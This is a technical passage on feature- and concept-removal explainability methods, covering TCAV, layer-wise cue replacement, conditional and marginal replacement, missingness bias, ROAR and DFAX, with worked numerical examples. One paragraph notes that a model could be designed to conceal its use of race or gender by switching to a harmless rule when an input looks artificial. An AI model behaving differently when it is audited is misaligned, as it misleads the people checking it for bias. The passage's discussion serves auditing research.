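LEACE and TCAV both rely on a direction inside the network that is supposed to represent the concept. An analyst can test whether this direction is related to the concept by removing the concept from the image and checking whether the score based on the direction falls along with the prediction.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) removed 41 concepts from photographs, such as stripes from images of zebras and grass from images of golf balls. They took 50 photographs of each class and asked OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 to remove the concept while keeping the image as similar as possible. They then ran four image classifiers on the original and edited photographs, recording the class probability and a concept score from Visual-TCAV, a later version of TCAV that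 estimates how much a concept contributed to the output.

Larger falls in the concept score tended to go with larger falls in the class probability. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and has a maximum of 1, was 0.656. Astolfi and colleagues take this as evidence that the edits removed the concepts.

The correlation is weaker evidence that the concepts caused the predictions. Some concepts are nearly inseparable from the class, such as "sphere" for golf balls and "honeycombed" for honeycombs, so an edit that removes the honeycomb pattern may leave no honeycomb to recognise. Both figures also depend on the network's output for the same class, so damage to the image could lower both, whether or not the network used the concept.

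The score also depends on which images define the concept. Astolfi and colleagues replaced the real example images with ones from three image generators, keeping the photographs and edits the same. The average fall in the concept score was between 0.013 and 0.016, compared with 0.031 for real examples. The concept directions from generated images had an average cosine similarity of only 0.54 to 0.59 with those from real images, where 1 would mean the same direction.

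### Replacing a visual cue layer by layer

An analyst can also remove a cue after a classifier has partly processed the original image. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) uses this approach to test how long a cue's influence stays at its original location.

Wang and Lu's main datasets contain deliberately misleading cues. Waterbirds has images of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds, and the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images. UrbanCars has images of city and country cars with two cues, a background and another object, each of which matches the type of car 95% of the time. Wang and Lu tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides the image into patches.

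For each cue, they did the following:

1. Make a second image without the original cue. The bird or car stays exactly the same.
2. Run the classifier on both images and save the internal states at each layer.
3. Return to the original run and choose one layer.
4. At the cue's location in that layer, replace the states with those from the second run.
5. Let the rest of the network finish, and compare the score of the originally predicted class with its scores in the two full runs.
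6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every layer, always starting from the untouched original run.

The result for layer l is

W = (original score − score after replacement at layer l) / (original score − score for the image without the cue).

Suppose the original image scores 5 and the image without the cue scores 3. If replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 3.2, W is 1.8/2 = 0.9, so the replacement reproduces most of the effect of removing the cue from the image. If replacement at a late layer lowers the score to 4.8, W is 0.1. Wang and Lu call it lock-in when W stays at or below 0.20 for three layers in a row.

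They also measure locality, the share of the difference between the two runs that lies at the cue's original location. In the table, depth runs from 0 at the first layer they tested to 1 at the last. The locality column includes only cues that showed both a lasting fall in locality and lock-in.

| Dataset | Network | Lock-in occurred | Median depth of lock-in | Locality fell before lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
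| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 | 84.7% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 0.57 | 88.5% |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 | 79.6% |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 0.62 | 82.9% |

Most cues therefore spread beyond their original location first. Somewhat later, replacing the states at that location stopped having much effect. These percentages describe only cues that clearly supported the prediction, because Wang and Lu kept a cue only if removing it from the image lowered the class's raw score by at least 0.5.

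The result is less strange than Wang and Lu's subtitle, "Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed", makes it sound, because the earlier layers have already processed the cue and step 4 replaces only part of their output. In a standard ViT, the prediction comes from a separate classification token, which the experiment never replaces. Swapping the image patches after the last layer therefore can't change the prediction, so the test's design guarantees some loss of influence near the end.

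They also trained a small network to reconstruct what the states at the cue's location would be without the cue. This correction worked best at a layer before lock-in for 83% to 91% of the cues with lock-in. If the best layer were random, it would fall before lock-in for about 60% of them, because the median lock-in depth was about 0.6. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of images, such as water birds on land, was 6.1 to 8.6 percentage points higher when the correction was applied at the best layer before lock-in than at the best layer after it.

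### Why early and late removal can disagree

Removing the same cue at different stages of a model can change the output by different amounts. Suppose an image has four locations, and a cue adds 1 to the first. The next layer spreads this evenly, so each location holds 0.25, and the output is the sum of all four. Removing the cue from the image lowers the output by 1. Replacing only the first location after the cue has spread lowers it by 0.25, although the output still depends on the cue just as much.

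Late removal can also take away too much. If the network represents "male" and "works in psychiatry" in similar directions, erasing gender may erase some information about the department. The same removal can leave some gender information behind, because LEACE guarantees only that no linear classifier can recover the concept from the altered representation. The remaining layers aren't linear and may still use traces of it.

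Removing a feature at the input also lets the network use other cues in its place. It may infer James's gender from his name, or recognise a bird by its beak when the background no longer helps. Editing a late layer skips any such response in the earlier layers. Removal at the input is therefore the better test of whether the final prediction depends on what is in the image, while late removal is more useful for finding where in the network the information is at that stage.

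### When an edit changes more than the concept

The main objection to all these comparisons is that the edited input may differ from the original in unintended ways. An image generator may blur the background while removing an object, and the classifier may respond to the blur. Edited inputs can also be unlike anything the model saw in training, which is a problem for removal methods in general.

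Wang and Lu can swap a background without changing the bird because the images in Waterbirds and UrbanCars are composites of separate layers. They reject a pair of images if the pixels outside the edited region differ on average by more than a rounding error. They also compare the two birds or cars with a separate vision model and inspect 100 pairs for each editing method. If more than 5% have visible faults, they revise the method and start again.

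These checks can't make the comparison neutral. In Waterbirds, the second image replaces a water background with a land background, or the other way round, so the fall in the score combines the loss of support from the old background with any opposition from the new one. In UrbanCars, the second image does lack the extra object, because it restores the background that was there before the object was added.

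A sham edit can separate the effect of the concept from the effect of editing. Wang and Lu replaced a water background with another water background, the same kind of edit but one that keeps the cue. They also replaced internal states at random locations covering as much area as the cue. Neither control reproduced the strong early influence followed by lock-in. When they enlarged the replaced area around the cue, lock-in came later but still occurred, so slightly misplaced boundaries don't seem to explain the lock-in.

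With text, the analyst can't keep every other word the same, because a change of gender may affect names, pronouns and anecdotes throughout. In the printed counterfactual for James, the interviewer no longer greets the nurse by name. Toker and colleagues asked 13 people to rate how likely it was that the same person wrote both texts, in parallel worlds that differed in one concept. The average rating was 4.44 out of 5, but 4.07 for job applications.

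The annotators also checked whether each text expressed the concept values given to GPT-4o. They found 100% of these values in the disease texts and 97.9% in the nursing interviews, but only 84.7% in the job applications. If an application never conveys the applicant's age, changing the age in the equations may give the model no new information. The measured effect is then small, even if the model would respond strongly to age when a text conveys it.

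## What should stand in for the removed feature

The four views disagree first about what should replace the removed feature. In the earlier example, the classifier returns 0.80 for the applicant with her own high income, 0.60 with a middle income and 0.40 with a low one. As before, half of all applicants have low incomes, a quarter have middle incomes and a quarter have high incomes. Suppose also that among applicants whose forms otherwise match hers, 80% have high incomes and 20% have middle incomes.

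| What replaces her high income | Prediction after removal | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| A low income | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Any level except her own, weighted by how common it is | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Any level, weighted by how common it is | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Any level, with equal weights | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Any level, weighted by how common it is among people like her | 0.76 | 0.04 |

All of these appear in established methods. Covert and colleagues list LIME as using the second for tabular data and Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method as using the fourth. Leaving out her own level keeps a common value from getting a small effect just because its replacement is often identical. But Covert and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully remove the feature, because the set of possible replacements still depends on the removed value.

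### Fixed values and blur

Replacing a feature with a fixed value compares the applicant with someone who has that value and is otherwise the same. The effect of 0.40 correctly measures how much better she does than she would with a low income. It misleads people who take the fixed value to mean "nothing", because an income of £0 or a black patch in a photograph is still information. A feature that already has the fixed value also gets an effect of zero, however much the model relies on it, so blacking out part of a black cat may not change the prediction.

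The choice of replacement matters even for a model that only adds up weighted features. Suppose the model computes 3x₁ + x₂ and the input is (1, 5). Setting each feature to zero gives effects of 3 and 5. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) also considers adding random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature. This raises the output by an average of 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so the effects are −1.5 and −0.5. Using noise instead of zero reverses the signs of the effects and makes x₁'s effect the larger one in size.

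Blurring part of a photograph tests whether the model needs the fine detail there. Covert and colleagues point out that a blur leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains in place. If the prediction stays the same, the model may still be using the shape that remains.

### Two columns with the same information

Suppose a form lists annual and monthly income, and half the applicants are high on both while the rest are low on both. The model uses only annual income, returning 0.80 if it is high and 0.40 if it is low. The applicant in this example has a high income.

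With marginal replacement, the analyst draws a new annual income from all applicants and ignores the monthly column. Half the draws are low, so the average prediction is 0.60 and the effect is 0.20. Replacing the monthly income doesn't change the prediction, because the model doesn't use it.

With conditional replacement, she draws the annual income only from people who share the applicant's monthly income. They all have high annual incomes, so the prediction stays at 0.80. Both columns now have a measured effect of zero, even though one of them determines the prediction.

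| Replacement | Effect of removing annual | Effect of removing monthly | Effect of removing both | Shapley values (annual, monthly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20, 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10, 0.10 |

Shapley values don't resolve the disagreement. Under conditional replacement, they give half the credit to a column that the model doesn't use, because the value of the column it does use can be inferred from that one.

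Marginal replacement shows what the model does with a column, so it suits an auditor who wants to know whether the model reads a forbidden feature. Conditional replacement shows how the average prediction would change if someone knew everything about the applicant except that feature. It can't distinguish this model from one that reads only the monthly column, because both return the same output for every real applicant.

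The weakness of marginal replacement is that it creates applicants who can't exist, with a high monthly income and a low annual one. This does no harm here because the model ignores the monthly column. But a second model could agree with the first on every real form and return 0.05 whenever the columns conflict. Removing either column would then give an average of 0.425 and an effect of 0.375, partly because of an output that no real applicant would receive.

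Covert and colleagues favour conditional replacement because it is the only option consistent with the standard rules of probability. In the example, if the analyst knows only that the monthly income is high, her prediction should equal the average for everyone with a high monthly income, which is 0.80. Marginal replacement gives 0.60 instead. This argument is strong if the output is meant to express what someone should believe given partial information. It is weaker for the auditor, who wants to know which columns the model uses.

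Conditional replacement is also harder to carry out. The analyst needs to know which incomes are plausible for every combination of the other features, but few applicants may share a given combination. Some methods train a second model to predict the first model's average output from an incomplete form, so the second model's errors affect the explanation. The standard SHAP software uses marginal replacement by default.

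Anyone taking the logical view faces the same choice when deciding whether impossible combinations of values count as possible inputs. On the causal view, giving the applicant a low income would change both columns, so the prediction would fall from 0.80 to 0.40 whichever column the model uses.

### Generated content

An image generator can fill a removed region with something that fits the rest of the picture. This is a form of conditional replacement, as is the simpler patch sampling that Zintgraf and colleagues used. Both methods can miss a region the model relies on, because the replacement may closely resemble what was removed.

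Picard and colleagues illustrate this with a model that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the analyst removes part of the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow, and the prediction barely changes. If she removes the dog, the generator may put snow there too, which makes the model more confident that the picture shows a husky. An analyst who trusted these effects would wrongly conclude that the snow was irrelevant and that the dog counted against "husky".

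The generated picture looks natural, so she can't spot the mistake by looking at it. Removing the entire background would help only if the generator didn't put snow back, which it might do because huskies often appear in snow. Someone who wants to test the effect of the snow has to ask the generator for a background without it, as in the concept edits used under the causal view.

### Inputs unlike the training data

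A photograph with a gray square in it is usually out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. The prediction may change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the model has lost useful information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that this makes it impossible to tell why a model does worse after removal.

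Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument needs strengthening. They point out that when an analyst replaces some features in the input to a single trained model and the output changes, the replacement clearly caused the change. Asking what the model would have returned if it had been trained on such inputs is asking about a different model.

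Hase and colleagues base their own objection on what people expect from an explanation. People expect it to show what the model learned to treat as evidence. But training does not teach a model how to handle inputs unlike any it has seen, so its outputs on them depend heavily on its random starting weights and the settings its designers chose. The researchers call an explanation "socially misaligned" when it conveys something different from what people take it to convey.

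Suppose BERT, a language model, is trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To remove a word, the analyst replaces it with a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a missing word. The word's effect is the model's output for that word minus its output for the mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment training data. Say "decent" gets a probability of 0.60 for "positive" in two training runs, but the mask token happens to get 0.50 in the first and 0.70 in the second. The effect of "decent" is then 0.10 in the first run and −0.10 in the second, so chance determines whether the word supports "positive".

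Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words by deleting the same random words with each and measuring the model's accuracy. Accuracy was highest when they replaced the words with the mask token or made the network ignore the removed positions. Setting the vectors representing the words to zero gave accuracy up to 10.45 percentage points lower than using the mask token. Averaging over plausible words suggested by a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

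That last result is a problem for conditional replacement. If the classifier's probabilities and the suggested words were both perfect, averaging would give the best possible prediction from the remaining words, so the poor result reflects errors in one or both. The filled-in texts may have been unusual inputs for the classifier, but a plausible new word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence.

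One remedy is to train the classifier on incomplete texts as well as complete ones. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, and raised accuracy on incomplete ones by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the choice of replacement made almost no difference.

Training on incomplete texts also reduced the measured effect of removing words. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Hase and colleagues searched at random for words whose removal would lower the classifier's confidence the most. Confidence fell by an average of 55.8 points for the ordinary classifier and 31.6 for the one trained on incomplete texts. The gap suggests that unfamiliar inputs contributed a lot to the larger fall, though it isn't an exact measure of their contribution because the two classifiers are different.

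### Masks that favour certain classes

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that strange inputs push predictions in particular directions, which is a bigger problem than if they only made predictions noisier. When they blacked out random patches of photographs, ResNet-50 began to predict "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton" far too often. It classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. They named this systematic shift missingness bias.

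The bias can also change the sign of a removal effect. Suppose covering any patch lowers the probability of the correct class by 0.10. A patch of empty background then appears to support that class, with an effect of 0.10. A patch with a true effect of −0.04, which counts against the class, has a measured effect of 0.06 and also appears to support it.

Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the same network with eight different mask colours and compared the top-ranked patches. Explanations made with different colours agreed with each other hardly more than random ones would.

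A vision transformer (ViT) showed less bias, because the analyst can leave out the removed patches instead of painting over them. Without a mask, LIME's explanations can't vary with the mask colour, so their perfect agreement isn't evidence that they are right. The predictions are better evidence of the reduced bias, since they mostly stayed the same or changed to a related class when patches were removed. Training ResNet-50 on images with missing patches also reduced the bias.

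Sridhar, Xue and Wong reported the same problem in medicine in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (March 2026). Their classifier correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible, its prediction changed to "healthy". Across many scans, masking pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when they avoided covering the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be. A removal test on such a classifier would make healthy tissue look like evidence of a tumour.

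They measure the bias by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare how often the model predicts each class before and after random masking. The divergence is zero if the frequencies stay the same. If a model classified half of the original scans and 90% of the masked ones as healthy, the divergence would be about 0.37, using natural logarithms.

Their correction, MCal, leaves the classifier unchanged and adjusts its raw scores:

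corrected scores = Wz + b.

Here z is the list of raw scores, one for each class, W is a table of numbers that mixes the scores, and b shifts them. To find W and b, the analyst collects pairs of original and masked inputs and adjusts W and b until the corrected output for each masked input matches the class predicted for the original as closely as possible. With four classes, as in the brain scans, there are only 20 numbers to find. The fitting problem is convex, so the usual methods won't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each amount of masking, because the bias grows as more of the input is masked.

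The correction was tested on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. Uncorrected models had bias values such as 0.170 for images and 0.102 for tables, while corrected ones had values such as 0.009 and 0.00002. The correction often did better than retraining the model on masked inputs or changing a vision transformer so that it ignored masked patches. But retraining was very effective for the brain scans, reducing the bias to 0.0007. A single correction for all amounts of masking usually did worse than retraining.

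These figures are impressive for such a small change, but zero isn't always the right target. If 15 of a scan's 16 patches are missing, the best a model can do may be to predict the most common class every time, which the measure would count as bias. MCal is also trained to restore the original prediction when the mask covers the tumour. Because its only input is the class scores, it can correct a general lean towards "healthy", but it can't recover lost information or identify which scans have lost the evidence.

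A dishonest developer could also exploit missingness bias. Sridhar and colleagues note that someone could design a model to conceal its use of race or gender from removal methods. The model could use gender on ordinary forms and switch to a harmless rule when a form looks artificial, so the analyst would measure the harmless rule instead.

### Removing information without making the image strange

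Ideally, a replacement would remove all the information in a region and still look normal to the model. In a study posted online in December 2025, Picard and colleagues looked for such a replacement among 11 common ones, including fixed colours, random noise and shuffled pixels.

An image counted as stranger the further it was from the closest training image in the network's internal representation. A replacement counted as removing more information the more it lowered the network's class scores. None of the replacements did well on both measures. The ones that removed more information also pushed images further from the training data.

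The two measures may overlap, because a strange image might itself lower the class scores. Some of the drop attributed to removed information could then come from the image's strangeness. The results still show a trade-off, but its size is harder to interpret.

Picard and colleagues also gave the network images that contained only a replacement. The network confidently predicted a class for most replacements, so one that looks blank to a person may still push the network toward a class.

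Picard and colleagues construct a blank image for each network. They start with the average frequency content of the dataset's images and adjust the picture until the values entering the network's last layer are close to zero. The resulting images look very different from one network to another. They balanced the two goals better than the standard replacements did, but they were designed for those goals. The near-zero values also apply to the whole image, so a piece of it pasted into a photograph may still contain something the network responds to.

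The choice of replacement also affects which explanation method scores best. In a deletion test, the analyst removes the pixels a method ranks highest first, and the method does better if the class score falls faster. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that their ranking depended heavily on the replacement. An insertion test starts with everything removed and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Its rankings varied less with the replacement, but about 80% of the score came from images far outside the training data. The rankings may have been consistent because the test kept rewarding methods for the same thing, which was making strange images look more like the training data.

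For linear models, they prove that the best ranking orders features by weight times value when removed features are set to zero. When noise is added instead, they say the best ranking puts the largest weights first, but their proof seems to have the order backwards. The noise raises each feature by half a unit on average, so the output stays lowest if the analyst starts with the smallest weights. The broader conclusion still holds, because the best order under noise depends only on the weights, not on the features' values.

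### Retraining without the feature

Hooker and colleagues avoid strange inputs by training a new model on data from which the features are already missing. Their procedure, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), works as follows:

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace a chosen share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
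4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat the training five times, then try other shares of pixels.

As a control, the researchers also removed pixels at random. ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.68% of the original ImageNet test images. With 90% of the pixels removed, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. So the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to recognise the objects, but the original network couldn't use it.

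By this test, many popular explanation methods were no better than random rankings at finding informative pixels. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR persistently favours blurry explanations. The removed region's shape might also help the new network, for example if the average-coloured area traces the outline of a bird.

The larger limitation of retraining, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the new network isn't the one that made the original prediction. In the two-column example, a bank could delete annual income and train a new model, which would learn to use monthly income and still return 0.80 for the applicant. The measured effect would be zero, although the original model uses only annual income. Retraining can help the bank decide whether to stop collecting a feature, because it shows whether a model can predict well without it, but it doesn't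 explain why the existing model approved someone.

Hooker and colleagues suggest removing progressively more features to detect such duplicates, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is gone. In a simulation with 16 features, four of them informative, they used the worst possible ranking, which removed the uninformative features first. Retrained models lost no accuracy until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to disappear. The model they didn't retrain got worse much sooner, which made the ranking look reasonable.

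### Using only real data points

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, propose to stop creating artificial inputs. They argue that a valid explanation must be based on the data distribution the classifier was built for, and that mixing one person's values with another's violates this requirement. Their method, DFAX, uses only real inputs and the classes the model has already predicted for them.

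For each feature, DFAX calculates

how common the person's value is among inputs given the same class − how common it is among all other inputs.

For example, if 60% of applicants predicted to repay have high incomes, compared with 20% of those predicted to default, a high income gets a score of 0.40 for someone in the first group. For numerical features, the method uses a smoothed estimate of how densely the data lie around the person's value. The method needs no new runs of the classifier, so an analyst can use it when access to the classifier is expensive or no longer available.

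The score avoids out-of-distribution inputs, but it measures a feature's association with the predicted class, not the effect of removing it. In the two-column example, suppose the bank approves anyone with a predicted probability of at least 0.5. Everyone it approves has high annual and monthly incomes, and everyone it refuses has low ones. Both columns therefore get a score of 1, even though the model uses only one of them.

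DFAX can also miss features that the model uses. If a model has learned the earlier rule about whether two coins differ, both coins score zero because heads is equally common in the two predicted classes.

Li and Ting concede that methods such as LIME serve a different purpose, which is to describe how a model behaves across the whole range of possible inputs. They think this has limited practical use, because people mostly care about the data on which the model will operate. But an auditor may care about a case that is rare in the data, or need to know which of two matching columns the model uses. The auditor can't find out which column it uses from real data if the columns never differ.

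### Deciding in a particular case

One practical check is to try several replacements that are likely to fail in different ways. Agreement between black, gray and white patches is weak evidence if all three make the image look unnatural. If a fixed value, marginal replacement and conditional replacement all lower the prediction, the evidence that the feature supports the class is stronger, because it doesn't depend on one way of replacing the feature.

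Disagreement between the marginal and conditional effects can also be useful. If a column has a marginal effect but no conditional effect, the model may be reading that column while other columns reveal its value. The analyst can test this by removing the matching columns together and drawing both values from the same real applicant, which avoids impossible combinations. For the model that reads only annual income, the joint effect is 0.20, the same as for removing that column alone. For the model that reacts to conflicting columns, the joint effect is also 0.20, but each single effect is 0.375 because removing one column alone creates impossible forms that inflate the effect.

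For an image, she can use a control like the earlier sham edits and cover an equal area of empty background instead of the suspicious region. If the probability of "tumour" drops as much in both cases, she has no reason from this test to attribute the prediction to the suspicious region.

The more thorough solution is to train the model people use on incomplete inputs, so that removing a feature creates the kind of input it was trained on. Built-in support for missing values isn't enough. XGBoost, a widely used program for building tree models, accepts missing values directly, but Sridhar and colleagues found that relying on this support increased the bias on two of their three tabular datasets. The model needs training examples with the relevant values missing, and someone should check its predictions on such inputs.

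Removing annual income can leave a model's prediction unchanged even if the model normally uses it, because the model can use monthly income instead. This can happen even when the model handles missing values perfectly.

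## What an unchanged prediction and the direction of a change can show

A prediction may stay the same after a feature is removed for any of five reasons, one of which is that a matching column takes the feature's place. An analyst can't tell from a single removal which reason applies.

| Why the removal effect is zero | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't use the feature | The form asks for a preferred branch, which appears nowhere in the model's formula | Removal changes nothing for any other applicant either |
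| Another feature does the same work | Two search results report the same fact | Removing both together changes the output |
| A condition elsewhere switches the feature off | The model counts a partner's income only on joint applications, and this applicant applied alone | Removal has an effect on a joint application |
| The probability is saturated | The model is almost certain before the removal and almost certain after it | The change shows up in log odds |
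| Positive and negative effects cancel | One replacement income raises the prediction and another lowers it by the same amount | The prediction moves for each replacement separately |

The first situation is the only one in which the feature is irrelevant, meaning that the model's output never depends on it. It is also the hardest to establish from outside. Unless the analyst can read the formula or try every combination of values, the feature may still matter for an applicant they haven't tested.

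### Saturated probabilities

Suppose that removing a feature lowers the log odds of a class from 8 to 6, using natural logarithms. The probability falls from 0.9997 to 0.9975, a drop of about 0.002, and an analyst who rounds to two decimals sees 1.00 both times. If removing the feature had instead lowered the log odds from 1 to −1, the probability would have fallen from 0.73 to 0.27. The log odds fall by 2 in both cases, but the drop in probability is more than 200 times as large in the second.

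Both the probability scale and the log-odds scale are correct. The bank's decision is the same at 0.9997 and 0.9975, so the feature hardly matters for that decision. But the same loss in log odds could have changed the decision for an applicant whose other features favoured her less.

*Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* gives real examples of such zeros. The paper takes a photograph of two zebras and makes three altered copies, one with a zebra's head removed and two with parts of the body removed. It runs five networks on all four pictures. AlexNet and Inception-v3 give "zebra" a score of 0.9999 every time. Three of the results for the other networks show how much the scale matters:

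| Network and removed part | Probability before and after | Effect in probability | Effect in natural log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, head | 0.9999, 0.9995 | 0.0004 | about 1.6 |
| DenseNet, head | 0.9805, 0.9711 | 0.0094 | 0.40 |
| DenseNet, part of the body | 0.9805, 0.9900 | −0.0095 | −0.68 |

Measured by the change in probability, the head is over 20 times more important to DenseNet than to VGG16, but measured by the change in log odds, it is about four times more important to VGG16. Rounding makes the log odds comparison imprecise. A printed score of 0.9999, for example, can correspond to log odds anywhere from 8.8 to 9.9.

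Log odds can reveal an effect that the probability scale has compressed, but some networks, including Inception-v3 and ResNet, still barely responded to the removals when the researchers skipped the final step that turns raw scores into probabilities. Their definition of saturation covers this case too, because it includes any output that stays the same when the remaining features are enough to support it. For example, a picture with one head removed still contains plenty of stripes. If the stripes are enough for the network, removing the head will barely change the output on either scale.

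### Keeping one part instead of removing it

The paper's remedy is to keep one feature, remove all the others and measure how far the output falls. The analyst credits that fall to the removed features in equal shares, repeats this for every feature and adds up each feature's shares.

In the paper's small example, the probability is the maximum of three features with values 1, 1 and 0. As in the OR problem, removing one feature at a time gives all three a score of 0. Keeping only the first feature or only the second leaves the output at 1, so there is no drop to divide. Keeping only the third lowers the output from 1 to 0, and the first two features each get half of that drop. The final scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

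For a photograph, the analyst cuts out a small square, enlarges it to the size the network expects and classifies it alone, so no pixels have to be invented. An explanation of VGG16 took 43 seconds using squares 20 pixels wide, moved five pixels at a time, compared with 87 minutes for the earlier method. In a picture of a tiger, this method marked the tiger as relevant, whereas the earlier one had marked the grass.

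The network must be able to recognise a fragment at a new size and in a new place. The paper therefore advises against the method for networks trained on centred objects, such as handwritten digits. The method has a more basic weakness when features work only together. Suppose three features are all 1, and the output is 1 only if the first two are both 1, so the third has no role. Keeping any one feature alone gives 0, a fall of 1, so all three features get a score of 1. Single removal gets this case right, with effects of 1, 1 and 0. Keeping one feature finds substitutes that single removal misses, but it also credits features that do nothing.

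### How to test for a zero

Before reporting that a feature had no effect, an analyst should decide how small an effect to ignore. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) sets this threshold by default to a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's outputs over the training data. If a bank's predicted probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.20, effects of up to 0.02 count as negligible.

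When the replacements are random draws, the measured effect is an average with some uncertainty. Suppose a researcher treats average effects between −0.02 and 0.02 as negligible. If the average over 100 draws is 0.004 and the standard deviation of the individual effects is 0.05, the 95% interval for the average is about −0.006 to 0.014. The whole interval lies within her range, so she can report that the average effect is negligible. With the same average and standard deviation from only ten draws, the interval would be about −0.03 to 0.04. This includes zero but also effects outside her range, so she needs more draws.

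Statisticians call the stricter approach an equivalence test. A common mistake is to infer that there is no effect merely because the interval contains zero, since a small sample can then be mistaken for evidence that a feature is irrelevant. Oh's procedure is open to this objection because one of its rules labels a feature inactive when the intervals for two of the feature's effects both contain zero. It computes these intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the draws many times and recalculating the average each time. With few draws, the intervals are wide, so the rule will label more features inactive.

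The number of draws needed depends on the model and the input. Zintgraf and colleagues used ten per patch because they saw no significant difference with more. In Oh's tests on six datasets, the sampling error of a feature's interaction effect was about 25% of the feature's importance with ten draws, 8% with 100 and 3% with 500.

Taking more draws doesn't reveal effects that cancel out. In an earlier example, three equally common incomes gave predictions of 0.70, 0.40 and 1.00 for an applicant whose own prediction was 0.70. The average effect is zero, and a large sample would only narrow the interval around it. The analyst should also average the absolute values of the individual effects, which here are 0, 0.30 and 0.30, giving 0.20.

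Formal tests of importance usually check instead whether a feature helps to predict the true outcome once the other features are known. In a conditional randomisation test, the analyst measures the model's error on applicants with known outcomes. She then replaces the income column with randomly drawn values that are plausible given the other columns and measures the error again, doing this 999 times. If only four of the 999 altered datasets give an error as low as the original dataset does, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. A high p-value doesn't establish that income is useless, for the same reason as before. And if annual income can be calculated exactly from monthly income, every draw restores the original column and the p-value is 1, even if the model relies heavily on annual income.

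### When a score falls and the probability rises

A nonzero effect has a sign, and its meaning depends on which output the analyst watches. Suppose a network gives classes A and B a raw score of 2 each. With two classes, the probability of A is

p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)),

so A starts at 0.50. After the analyst removes a feature, A's score is 1.5 and B's is 0.5. A's score has fallen, which suggests that the feature supported A. But A's probability has risen from 0.50 to 0.73, a removal effect of −0.23, which suggests that the feature opposed A.

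Both descriptions are correct. The feature had been adding 0.5 to A's score and 1.5 to B's, so it was evidence for A and stronger evidence for B. This could explain why the elephant maps of Zintgraf and colleagues looked alike before normalisation (which makes the probabilities sum to 1) but different after it. A trunk might raise the score of every kind of elephant but lower the probability of one kind by raising another's score more.

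Whether a class's raw score rises or falls after the removal can depend on an arbitrary detail of how the network represents its answer, even though raw scores seem to offer a purer measure of what the network associates with A. Adding the same number to every class's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A second network could therefore start from the same scores of 2 and 2 and give 2.5 and 1.5 after the removal. Its probabilities would match the first network's at both steps, but A's score would rise instead of fall. The difference between two classes' scores doesn't have this problem, and it suits someone who wants to know why the network chose A over B.

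### Averaging probabilities or log odds

The difference between two probabilities always has the same sign as the difference between their log odds. With several replacements, the signs can differ, because the analyst has to decide what to average.

Suppose the original probability is 0.60 and two equally likely replacements give 0.99 and 0.15.

| What the analyst averages | Original | Average after removal | Removal effect | Reading |
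|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.03 | Supportive |
| Log odds (base 2) | 0.58 | 2.06 | −1.48 | Opposed |

In log odds, the rise from 0.60 to 0.99 is much larger than the drop from 0.60 to 0.15, so the first replacement has the greater effect on the second row. In probabilities, the drop of 0.45 is slightly larger than the rise of 0.39.

A method that reports log odds may not average them. Zintgraf and colleagues' algorithm averages the ten probabilities and then converts the result to log odds, which gives an effect of +0.18 in this example. This order always preserves the sign of the plain probability difference. For raw scores, however, their formula averages the scores themselves. Their maps from before and after normalisation therefore differ in both the output used and the order of averaging, and either difference could cause a reversal between the maps.

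Averaging probabilities is better justified if removing a feature is meant to represent not knowing its value. If the applicant's income is equally likely to be either of two values, and the classifier is right about each, then 0.57 is the correct probability for someone who doesn't know the income. Averages of log odds are also very sensitive to overconfidence. Raising 0.99 to 0.9999 would add only 0.005 to the average probability but 3.3 to the average log odds.

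Neither "supportive" nor "opposed" is a good summary for this applicant, because one alternative income would have helped her a lot and the other would have hurt her. The analyst can report both results instead. When every replacement lowers the probability, the effect is positive however the analyst averages.

### Six ways in which a feature can act

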